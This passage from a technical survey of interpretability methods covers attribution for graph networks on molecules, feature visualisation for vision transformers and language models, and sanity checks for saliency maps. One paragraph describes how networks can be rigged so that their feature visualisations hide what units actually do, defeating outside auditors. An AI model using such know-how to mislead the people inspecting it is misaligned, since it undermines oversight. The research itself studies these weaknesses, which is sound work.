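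Suppose every atom starts with the single number 1, W is 1, and the readout adds up the final values. After one layer the three atoms hold 2, 3 and 2. After two layers they hold 5, 7 and 5, so the output is 17. An attribution can divide this 17 among the atoms' features, the bonds or the paths the information took.

### Atom scores

Gradient × input applies to the atoms' features as to any other input, and here it gives the three atoms scores of 5, 7 and 5. In *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Pope and colleagues adapted four image-classifier methods, including Grad-CAM, to molecules. They published a fuller version in 2019. On a molecule, Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over the atoms instead of over image positions.

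The score belongs to an atom, so there is no grid to rebuild or enlarge. But by the last layer, an atom's vector also contains a lot of information from its neighbours. In the example, the oxygen gets a score of 5, of which 2 came from the oxygen itself and 3 from the carbons.

The scores also depend on the layer. After the first layer, Grad-CAM gives about 4.7, 7 and 4.7, and a variant that multiplies each atom's value by its own gradient gives 4, 9 and 4. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) adds up the maps from layers 1, 3 and 7 of a seven-layer network. It also keeps negative scores, so an atom can count against a predicted biological effect.

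### The gradient of a bond

A bond is either there or not, so the output has no derivative with respect to it until someone replaces the 1 in Λ by a continuous weight. Let λ be the weight of the C₂=O bond in both directions. The output becomes

f(λ) = 9 + 6λ + 2λ²

At λ = 1 the slope is 6 + 4 = 10, but deleting the bond lowers the output by only 8, from 17 to 9. The gradient overstates the effect of deletion because Λ enters both layers, so the output includes a term with the square of the bond's weight. Averaging the slope from λ = 0 to λ = 1 would give exactly 8.

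In a trained network, the error can be far larger. No training molecule had a bond of weight 0.97, so training does not determine how the network responds to one. If the output has saturated, the slope may be zero even though deleting the bond would reverse the prediction. Deletion also has a drawback, because acetaldehyde without its double bond is no longer a molecule.

Many networks also give each bond a feature vector for its type, such as single or double. Differentiating the prediction with respect to that vector needs no artificial weight, but the resulting score reflects the bond's type, not whether the connection exists.

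### Walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score whole routes through the network. A walk names one atom at the input and one after each layer, and each step either follows a bond or stays put. With two layers, a walk in acetaldehyde has three entries, such as C₁→C₂→O. One can count the walks by their middle atom:

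- C₁ in the middle: 2 possible starts × 2 possible ends = 4
- C₂ in the middle: 3 × 3 = 9
- O in the middle: 2 × 2 = 4

That makes 17 walks, and in this simple network each one contributes 1 to the output of 17. Nine never cross the C₂=O bond, six cross it once and two cross it twice. Deleting the bond removes the eight walks that cross it, which lowers the output by 8, but the gradient is 6 + 4 = 10 because each double crossing is counted twice.

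For a real network, their method, GNN-LRP, divides the prediction using the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, but keeps a separate share for each walk. In the example, C₂ ends with 7, the sum of the first-layer values 2, 3 and 2. The oxygen's 2 is the sum of 1 from C₂ and 1 from the oxygen itself, so the walk C₂→O→C₂ scores 1. Adding up the scores of all walks that start at an atom gives its ordinary atom score, here 5, 7 and 5 for the three atoms.

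The same procedure with gradient × input at every step is exact if the network is piecewise linear and has no bias terms. Schnake and colleagues prefer LRP because it handles biases and noisy gradients in deep networks better.

They tested the rankings by adding nodes to an empty graph, highest-scored first, and averaging the network's output over the steps. On a synthetic task, one network's average was 3.92 with GNN-LRP, 3.60 with LRP scores for single nodes and 1.39 with a random order. GNN-LRP was best or joint best on six of the seven networks in this test, and on all seven when they removed unimportant nodes instead.

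They also applied it to SchNet, a network that predicts molecular energies from atom types and distances. Across 1,000 molecules, the average contribution of a bond rose from single to double to triple bonds, so in acetaldehyde one would expect C₂=O to contribute more than C₁–C₂. SchNet's input did not include bond types, so the network had evidently learned something equivalent.

The drawback is that the basic procedure needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks grows quickly with the number of layers. Acetaldehyde has 41 walks in a three-layer network and 1,393 in a seven-layer one. In a molecule of 35 atoms with about two bonds each, every step has three options, so seven layers allow roughly 35 × 3⁷ ≈ 77,000 walks.

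One shortcut is to ignore which atom a walk visits in some layers, which merges many walks into one pass. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) speeds up the scoring of whole groups of atoms. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) searches only for the highest-scoring walks, using an algorithm whose computation grows polynomially with depth instead of exponentially. The search is exact for walks between individual neurons but approximate for walks between atoms.

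### Learned edge masks

GNNExplainer, introduced by Ying and colleagues in 2019, also uses gradients, but to search for an explanation. It gives every edge an adjustable number R, squeezes it into a mask value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and multiplies the edge by it. Gradient ascent then adjusts the numbers to maximise

f(σ(R) ⊙ Λ)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The network's own weights stay fixed. Since keeping every edge is usually a good way to preserve a prediction, the method adds penalties that favour small, clear-cut masks.

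The size of the penalty can decide which bonds the mask keeps. In the example, keeping both bonds gives an output of 17, keeping either one gives 9, and keeping neither gives 3 because the self-loops remain. Suppose we subtract a penalty p from the output for each bond kept. The best mask keeps both bonds when p is below 7 and neither when p is above 7. No penalty makes it best to keep just one, even though each bond clearly matters. The search also tries fractional bonds, so its result can depend on how the network behaves on inputs that never occur.

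In Schnake and colleagues' tests, GNNExplainer performed nearly as well as GNN-LRP overall and narrowly beat it on the task of adding words to film reviews (20.23 against 20.05). However, its masks cannot distinguish the path C₁→C₂→O from two unrelated uses of the same bonds.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Molecules allow a test that photographs rarely do. If the label is "contains an aldehyde group", a program can mark the atoms that determine it. In 2020 Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, built a large comparison on this idea. Their four molecular classification tasks were:

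- a benzene ring
- fluoride and a carbonyl group (C=O)
- an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl group
- an amine, an ether and a benzene ring

The molecules came from McCloskey and colleagues' *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018). Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added a solubility regression task, in which every atom has a known weight, and three tasks on artificial graphs. For classification they measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked atom outranks a randomly chosen unmarked one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

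They tried 195 configurations for each combination of network design, method and task, and kept the most accurate tenth, all with over 95% accuracy. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) generally did best. CAM multiplies each atom's final vector by the output weights, so it works only if the readout simply pools the atoms. Attention weights did poorly. The simplest design, a graph convolutional network, gave the most accurate attributions.

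Another experiment trained the networks to learn a wrong rule. The label depended on one group of atoms, but a second group appeared alongside it more and more often in the training data. As the networks came to rely on both groups, a good method should have highlighted both. CAM and integrated gradients again did best on two of the network designs. The attributions' accuracy, measured against the marked atoms, also fell late in training, even without overfitting. The benchmark does not show whether the attributions got worse or the networks had changed their rule.

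### Does the network use the planted answer?

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that a network can learn the labels without using the pattern that the data set's designers planted. For example, if a data set contains only aldehydes and hydrocarbons, a network can classify every molecule by detecting oxygen. A faithful attribution would then highlight only the oxygen in acetaldehyde and lose marks for missing the carbons, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the whole group would score perfectly.

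Artificial graphs can have the same weakness. If the planted pattern is a square with a triangle on top, and the graphs contain no other triangles, a network only has to detect the triangle to recognise the pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists the way researchers generate artificial data among the common pitfalls. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, also questions whether models use the supposed ground truth.

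Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tried to answer the objection with a benchmark of 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, from detecting a boron atom to counting rings. They replaced the marked atoms with carbon and reran their best network. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from over 99% to below 1% for single atoms, and from 99% to 9% for indole, a double ring with one nitrogen. For a varied set of patterns called PAINS, it fell only from 94% to 40%, so the network was probably also using other features of those molecules.

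The check is weaker for patterns made mostly of carbon. In indole it changes only the nitrogen, and in acetaldehyde it would change only the oxygen. A large drop shows that the network's prediction depends on that atom, but doesn't show whether it depends on the carbons around it.

The benchmark also tests whether a method avoids singling out atoms when a molecule doesn't contain the pattern. The table gives the AUROC for molecules with the pattern, and the share of molecules without it in which no atom's score stood out. Both are averages over the seven tasks.

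| Method | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SubgraphX (searches for influential subgraphs) | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Gradient methods found patterns well but often highlighted something when no pattern was present. They did less well on bonds, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.70, although the bond results leave out the three easy single-atom tasks.

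Highlighting an atom in a molecule that lacks the pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. Acetone, for example, contains C=O but isn't an aldehyde, and a network might reasonably score it higher than a hydrocarbon.

### Networks with known rules

Setting a network's weights by hand removes the doubt about what it learned. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such networks, each detecting one chemical pattern, and found no errors on millions of molecules. The network for the aldehyde group computes two values for each atom n. Aₙ is positive if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and Bₙ is positive if it is a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to another atom. In acetaldehyde, only C₂ meets both conditions.

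They gave every network two alternative readouts. One takes the largest value of AₙBₙ. The other limits the output to between 0 and 1:

r = ReLU(1 − Πₙ ReLU(1 − AₙBₙ))

If A and B are both 1 for C₂, its factor is ReLU(0) = 0, so the whole product is 0 and r = 1. Software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so no gradient passes back through it. The table shows the average AUROC over the 14 patterns.

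| Method | Largest value | Limited output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer, default settings | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Both readouts give the same classifications, but the plain gradient drops from nearly perfect to useless. Taking the largest value has a different fault, because the gradient then reaches only one aldehyde group in a molecule that contains two.

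Integrated gradients can fail too. Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt the aldehyde detector with six layers instead of one, adding messages between neighbours that never affect the decision. Integrated gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly in the original, but did so for only 7.6% of molecules in the new version. The two networks make the same predictions for every real molecule tested, but the path from the baseline passes through inputs with fractional atoms, where their outputs can differ.

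In another hand-built network, the prediction depended on the presence of the oxygen in a C=O group, but the oxygen's internal vector was all zeros, so gradient × input and integrated gradients assigned it zero attribution. An atom can therefore matter through its place in the graph even when its features contribute nothing.

These networks show that a failure is possible and why it happens. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using them to rank methods, since nobody knows how often trained networks contain the same structures. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* shows that even when a network outputs its own explanation with each prediction, the explanation can be unrelated to how the network decides, and that most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this.

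### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every atom in a molecule attend to every other, so information doesn't have to travel along bonds. Ali and colleagues tested their CP-LRP method, which treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, on a graph transformer called Graphormer. One task was to predict which of 1,522 compounds inhibit an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. When they added atoms in order of their scores, the area under the curve of the correct class's probability was 0.707 with CP-LRP, 0.646 with gradient × input and 0.624 in random order. Treating only the normalisation divisors as constants gave 0.702, while treating only the attention weights as constants gave 0.645, no better than gradient × input.

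They also removed the atoms with the smallest scores first, which should change the output little. Gradient × input had an error of 2.06, slightly worse than the 1.95 for a random order, while CP-LRP had an error of 1.61. On handwritten digits cut into patches, the two methods scored almost the same when patches were added (0.942 and 0.948), so the correction helped much more on molecules.

These scores cover only atoms. Graphormer receives information about bonds and distances largely through its attention scores, so CP-LRP would assign no relevance to the double bond in acetaldehyde for directing attention from C₂ to the oxygen.

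## Can optimised inputs show what a unit responds to in transformers and language models?

Attribution starts from a given molecule, sentence or photograph. Feature visualisation needs no such example, because it uses the gradient to build an input that strongly activates a chosen unit. Simonyan and colleagues did this for the classes of an image classifier, and the same recipe applies to any unit inside a network. One looks for the input x that maximises

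a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on unrealistic inputs and λ sets its weight. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats one step many times, with the network's weights fixed:

x ← x + η · ∂(a(x) − λR(x))/∂x

where η is the step size.

### Why the pictures come out as noise

Without a penalty, the search usually ends in noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Noise can be so effective because many small changes add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the activation's slope with respect to each number has a magnitude of 0.001, moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that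 increases the activation raises it by about 1.5, although the change looks like faint speckle. Olah and colleagues also found that pooling layers, and convolutions that skip positions, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They don't consider the cause fully understood.

A smoothness penalty, such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels, suppresses the noise but also discourages real edges. Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer reliably activates the unit. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

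They also optimised the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies instead of as pixels, scaling the waves so that fine patterns grow more slowly. This slows the build-up of noise but does not prevent it. A stronger constraint is to search only among the outputs of an image generator. The pictures then look like photographs, but it is hard to tell how much of their content comes from the generator and how much from the network under study.

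### MACO

On a vision transformer, even the wave method with all its transformations gave pictures with far more fine detail than photographs contain, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, makes it impossible. In one dimension, each wave has the form

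r · cos(kx + φ)

The magnitude r sets the wave's strength, and the phase φ sets where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases. It needs no penalty and only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

Fel and colleagues generated images for 500 ImageNet classes and tested them on six other classifiers. When the images came from a standard vision transformer, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 48–84% of those made with MACO and 25–62% of those made with the older wave method. The images therefore contain class features that other networks share.

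However, making the pictures more realistic can weaken the response they produce. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the class logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less like photographs. Fel and colleagues also warn that a unit may respond to something outside the normal range of photographs. For example, if a classifier has learned to rely on an unnatural fine texture, a method that fixes the magnitudes could hide it.

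### Readable and unreadable layers in vision transformers

A vision transformer has no feature maps, so researchers must first define what counts as a unit. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) chose a single entry of the activation vector and maximised its sum over all patches. They used a smoothness penalty, random shifts, colour changes and noise.

Within a block, the queries, keys and values gave high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers, while the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers gave readable pictures. These pictures progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones, as in convolutional networks. The researchers applied the method to 38 models.

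Ghiasi and colleagues suggest crowding as the explanation. In ViT-B/16, queries, keys and values have 768 entries, while the feed-forward layer expands each vector to 3,072 before compressing it again. If the model packs more than 768 features into the narrow vectors, each entry must mix several, whereas the wide layer can keep them more separate. The comparison can't confirm this, because the feed-forward layer also applies its nonlinearity to each hidden neuron separately, which is why Arora and colleagues expected such neurons to specialise in language models.

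Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) wrote in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that vision transformers had no generally accepted visualisation method, and they declined to use this one because they found one of its steps hard to justify.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the same procedure to intermediate layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers, using wave parameters, random transformations and 1,000 steps. The target is a channel in a convolutional network and, in ViT-B/16, one entry of the vectors between blocks, combined over all tokens. The first two transformer layers produced dots, lines and stripes, and by layer 5 the patterns were complex and covered the whole image. When the target was a class logit, the transformer's images were more diffuse than those from three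 convolutional networks.

Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models form more abstract features, but their only transformer was also their largest model, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of architecture. They judged the pictures by eye and showed only layers 1 to 5 of the transformer. Ghiasi and colleagues had found that narrow vectors give roughly meaningful pictures in early layers and fail in deeper ones, so the layers shown are the easier ones to visualise.

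Optimised inputs may be poorly suited to some units in a transformer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a learned feature that detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one patch. Random shifts during optimisation favour patterns that work at any alignment, so an optimised picture would probably show a corner but not this restriction. Other features respond to a particular row or column of the image, and a picture has no obvious way to show that the content is irrelevant. The study presented its features through the photographs, patches and classes that activated them most. In every layer, raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons.

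Another approach is to visualise what a component outputs instead of what activates it. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) amplify one attention head's output, block its effects on later components and pass the model's final output to an image generator. Ablating heads whose images resembled the input tended to change the model's output more. They cite Daujotas (2024), who visualised sparse-autoencoder features in a similar way. The generator can add details of its own, which is also a weakness of optimising through a generator.

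### From pixels to tokens

Because text is discrete, gradient ascent on a token's embedding almost never ends at a real token, and rounding the result to the nearest token may lose the high activation. Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, at 0 and 1. A neuron's activation peaks at 8 when the embedding is 0.4, but is 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1. Ascent ends at 0.4, and rounding gives the token at 0, which activates the neuron less than the token at 1 does.

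One answer is to relax the choice of token. Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The probabilities come from adjustable scores s with random noise n added:

p = softmax((s + n)/T)

Gradient ascent adjusts the token scores, and a low temperature T pushes the mixture towards a single token. Ignoring the noise, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 0.2. Poerner, Roth and Schütze used this kind of relaxation in 2018. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) describe it as moderately successful on small models and report that a similar attempt by Bäuerle and Wexler on BERT failed.

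Thompson and colleagues keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. They maximise

a(t) − λ · H(t)

where t is the prompt and H(t) is its cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model at each token. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy. The search works as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. Run a backward pass for each prompt to estimate how much every possible token swap would help, and keep the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
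3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one such swap at a random position.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants, and keep the best one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
5. Repeat from step 2, 300 times in all. Every 30 rounds, restart from a single prompt to escape dead ends.

Step 4 measures each variant's actual activation, so a poor gradient estimate can waste a trial or miss a good token, but it cannot inflate a prompt's measured activation. One search took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

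### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-12B. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases that introduce examples:

| Prompt found by the search | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "… to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
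| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |

Passages of this length in the model's training data have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and values below about 6 are within the normal range. Which prompt scores higher depends on λ. With λ = 0.5, the first prompt scores 7.34 − 1.74 = 5.60 and the last scores 10.13 − 3.84 = 6.29. With λ = 1, they score 3.86 and 2.45, so the fluent first prompt scores higher.

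The search also found the Spanish word "ejemplo", misspellings such as "exmaple", and unlikely combinations such as "ie example". The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which is hard to see in ordinary text because writers rarely use two of them together. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the best synthesised prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of training text.

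This advantage did not extend to every target. In another test, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. The search found prompts that matched these directions better than any passage in 100 million tokens of real text. But when they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, real passages did slightly better, because much of the search's gain had come from text that nobody would write.

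The strongest prompts can also make a neuron seem more selective than it is. At activations below 5, the "example" neuron responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. Even at its highest activations, a neuron in layer 3 responded to list numbers, words for components and "depending", and the researchers could not identify its function. Results also varied with the random starting point. Across 60 searches on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single failed search is weak evidence about a neuron.

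Sparse-autoencoder features should be better targets, since training encourages each one to represent a single thing. Input optimisation needs only a differentiable activation, so it applies to these features directly. Thompson and colleagues recommended this as a next step but did not try it.

### Predicting a unit from its pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, the convolutional network for which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two photographs activated it more. Chance accuracy was 50%, and participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised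 references and 92% with photographs from the dataset. With only one reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

This test may favour photographs, because its reference and test images are all photographs. The argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. The same photographs may most strongly activate a neuron that detects dogs' eyes and one that detects whole dog faces, but the two neurons' optimised images should differ.

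*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and were asked which copy still activated the unit strongly. They were right about 67% of the time with optimised images as references, 66–67% with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. The optimised images helped a little, but no more than the other references, even though the claim implies they should have helped more on this task.

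In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the first kind of test to nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs again helped more than synthesised pictures, and newer, larger models were no easier to interpret than Inception V1. They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy with synthesised pictures fell almost to chance, so the pictures were little help in predicting the unit's behaviour even just below its maximum.

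In a covering task with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues found that MACO helped people significantly more than the older wave method, which was no better than showing nothing. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks. The study did not include photographs as references, so it does not show whether MACO helps as much as photographs do. Thompson and colleagues did not run a comparable test for text.

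### Pictures that differ from behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. They built a unit A that responds to feathers but whose picture shows a doughnut. It combines a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images:

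B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is large, say 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 5 and D = 0, B is 0 and C is 5, so A responds as F does. During visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and gradient ascent on A produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used this technique to scramble the pictures for a whole layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, which needs no classifier, they made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on such pictures if the developer might want to hide something.

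Their next test used an ordinary Inception V1 that nobody had tampered with. For each class, they compared the units activated by the optimised picture with those activated by photographs of that class. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised pictures scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. They conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes photographs.

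That conclusion may be too strong. We should expect some of the difference, because a picture that isolates the cause of a response should leave out the grass and sky that photographs of an animal share. The difference is harder to explain this way in the middle layers, whose units supposedly detect parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum, and its values there, is almost no help in predicting the values in between. For example, x and x¹⁰⁰ both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes is guaranteed to predict better than guessing the midpoint between their values everywhere. This is a worst-case result, and the 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' test shows that pictures can still be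 informative in practice.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation use it to suggest what a unit does, not to prove it. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and they checked the hypotheses they formed with it against real images. One neuron's picture seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with a similar colour and texture, broadly supported this.

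Geirhos and colleagues recommend much the same practice, using the pictures to explore but not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods. Dataset examples can show that a feature responds to more than its picture suggests. In a transformer trained to match images with captions, Ghiasi and colleagues found a feature whose picture showed a crowd of people. The photographs that activated it most strongly suggested that it responded to many copies of any object.

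Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that the optimised images for transformers had better backgrounds than those for convolutional networks, and tested whether transformers make more use of backgrounds. When they covered the main object in ImageNet photographs, ViT-B/16 had a normalised top-5 accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 18.7% for ResNet-50. But ViT-B/16 also did better when they covered the background instead, with 95.6% against 89.7%. The transformer may therefore just cope better with missing parts of an image, which one would not have guessed from the optimised images alone.

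## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Researchers have no known correct attribution for a trained network to compare against, so they test for things that should follow if an attribution is right. For example, it should change when the network's weights change, and removing an input with a high score should affect the output. These tests can give the wrong result for both good and bad attributions.

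### Randomised networks

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomising an image classifier layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

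Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, while guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the weights were random. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were random, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. If four pixels have values of 5, 0, 0 and 3 and every random gradient is 1 or −1, the sizes of the scores are always 5, 0, 0 and 3. Someone judging by eye could mistake such a map for an explanation of the network.

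Passing the randomization test proves little, however. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. It also found that the test contradicts deletion tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomization test, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image with a blurred copy.

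Failing the test isn't conclusive either. If only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still don't respond to smooth areas such as a lake or a lawn, so a faithful map should still leave those areas blank. In ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class logits strongly correlated with the originals, partly because skip connections carry the signal around that layer.

The choice of images matters as well. If an image shows a handwritten digit on a black background, a map can highlight only the digit, whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore combined pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. The maps for an untrained network covered both photographs. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant one, as did the plain gradient. The evidence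 is a set of example maps, but it suggests that guided backpropagation's earlier failure was partly due to the task.

Integrated gradients passes the randomisation test more easily on text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised a BERT film-review classifier layer by layer, and the typical similarity between the old and new word scores fell to about zero. A word's score is the sum of hundreds of products, one for each embedding entry, and the positive and negative products largely cancel once the weights are random. Embeddings also have no visible outline that could survive the randomisation.

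For vision transformers, the result depends on how one compares the maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised ten layers of ViT-B/16 and of the larger ViT-L/16, and the maps generally changed a lot. But most of the gradient-based methods they tested on their image classifiers reacted little when they shuffled the image's pixels. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer that produces its own relevance map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which suggests failure, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

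This contradiction is possible because smooth, positive maps have a high cosine similarity. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank the patches in opposite orders, but their similarity is 0.99. A randomisation test can therefore detect a method that ignores the weights, provided the test compares signed scores and rankings. It can't show which of two methods is more accurate.

### Deleted inputs and retraining

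Deletion tests check an attribution against the network's behaviour, but they feed the network inputs unlike anything in its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still in the damaged photographs, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unlike its training data.

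ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result and measures their accuracy. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient.

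Retraining fixes one problem but creates another, because the new network may not work like the one whose attribution is under test. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "excellent", and every review that contains it also contains "superb". If we delete "excellent" and retrain, the new classifier can use "superb" instead and remain just as accurate, so a correct attribution would look wrong. ROAR measures how much useful information was found only in the deleted inputs, which may not be what the original network used.

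The replacement value can also reveal the class. If a method blanks out exactly the pixels that show a dog, a retrained network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that found problems with a fixed replacement value, including the one that introduced ROAD, an alternative test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both tests favour blurry maps, so a method may score better simply by smoothing its maps.

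Retraining also takes far too much computation for large language models. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of deletion on three datasets, and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. Researchers therefore usually test attributions on the original language model and accept that some inputs will be unnatural.

A realistic replacement, such as BERT's mask token or the counterfactual values in activation patching, reduces the problem. When no replacement is clearly right, trying two helps, because the choice can affect which method scores best, as it did for MambaLIFT. The researcher must also choose whether to remove inputs one at a time or together, which is the issue behind the dispute over leave-one-out.

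### Planted shortcuts and grammar

Another way to test an attribution is to use a task where it is known which inputs the model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added shortcuts to text datasets by planting artificial words that determined the label. The trained classifiers learned to rely on these words, so a good attribution should rank them first. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while the gradient norm, which many researchers considered too crude, worked remarkably well for BERT.

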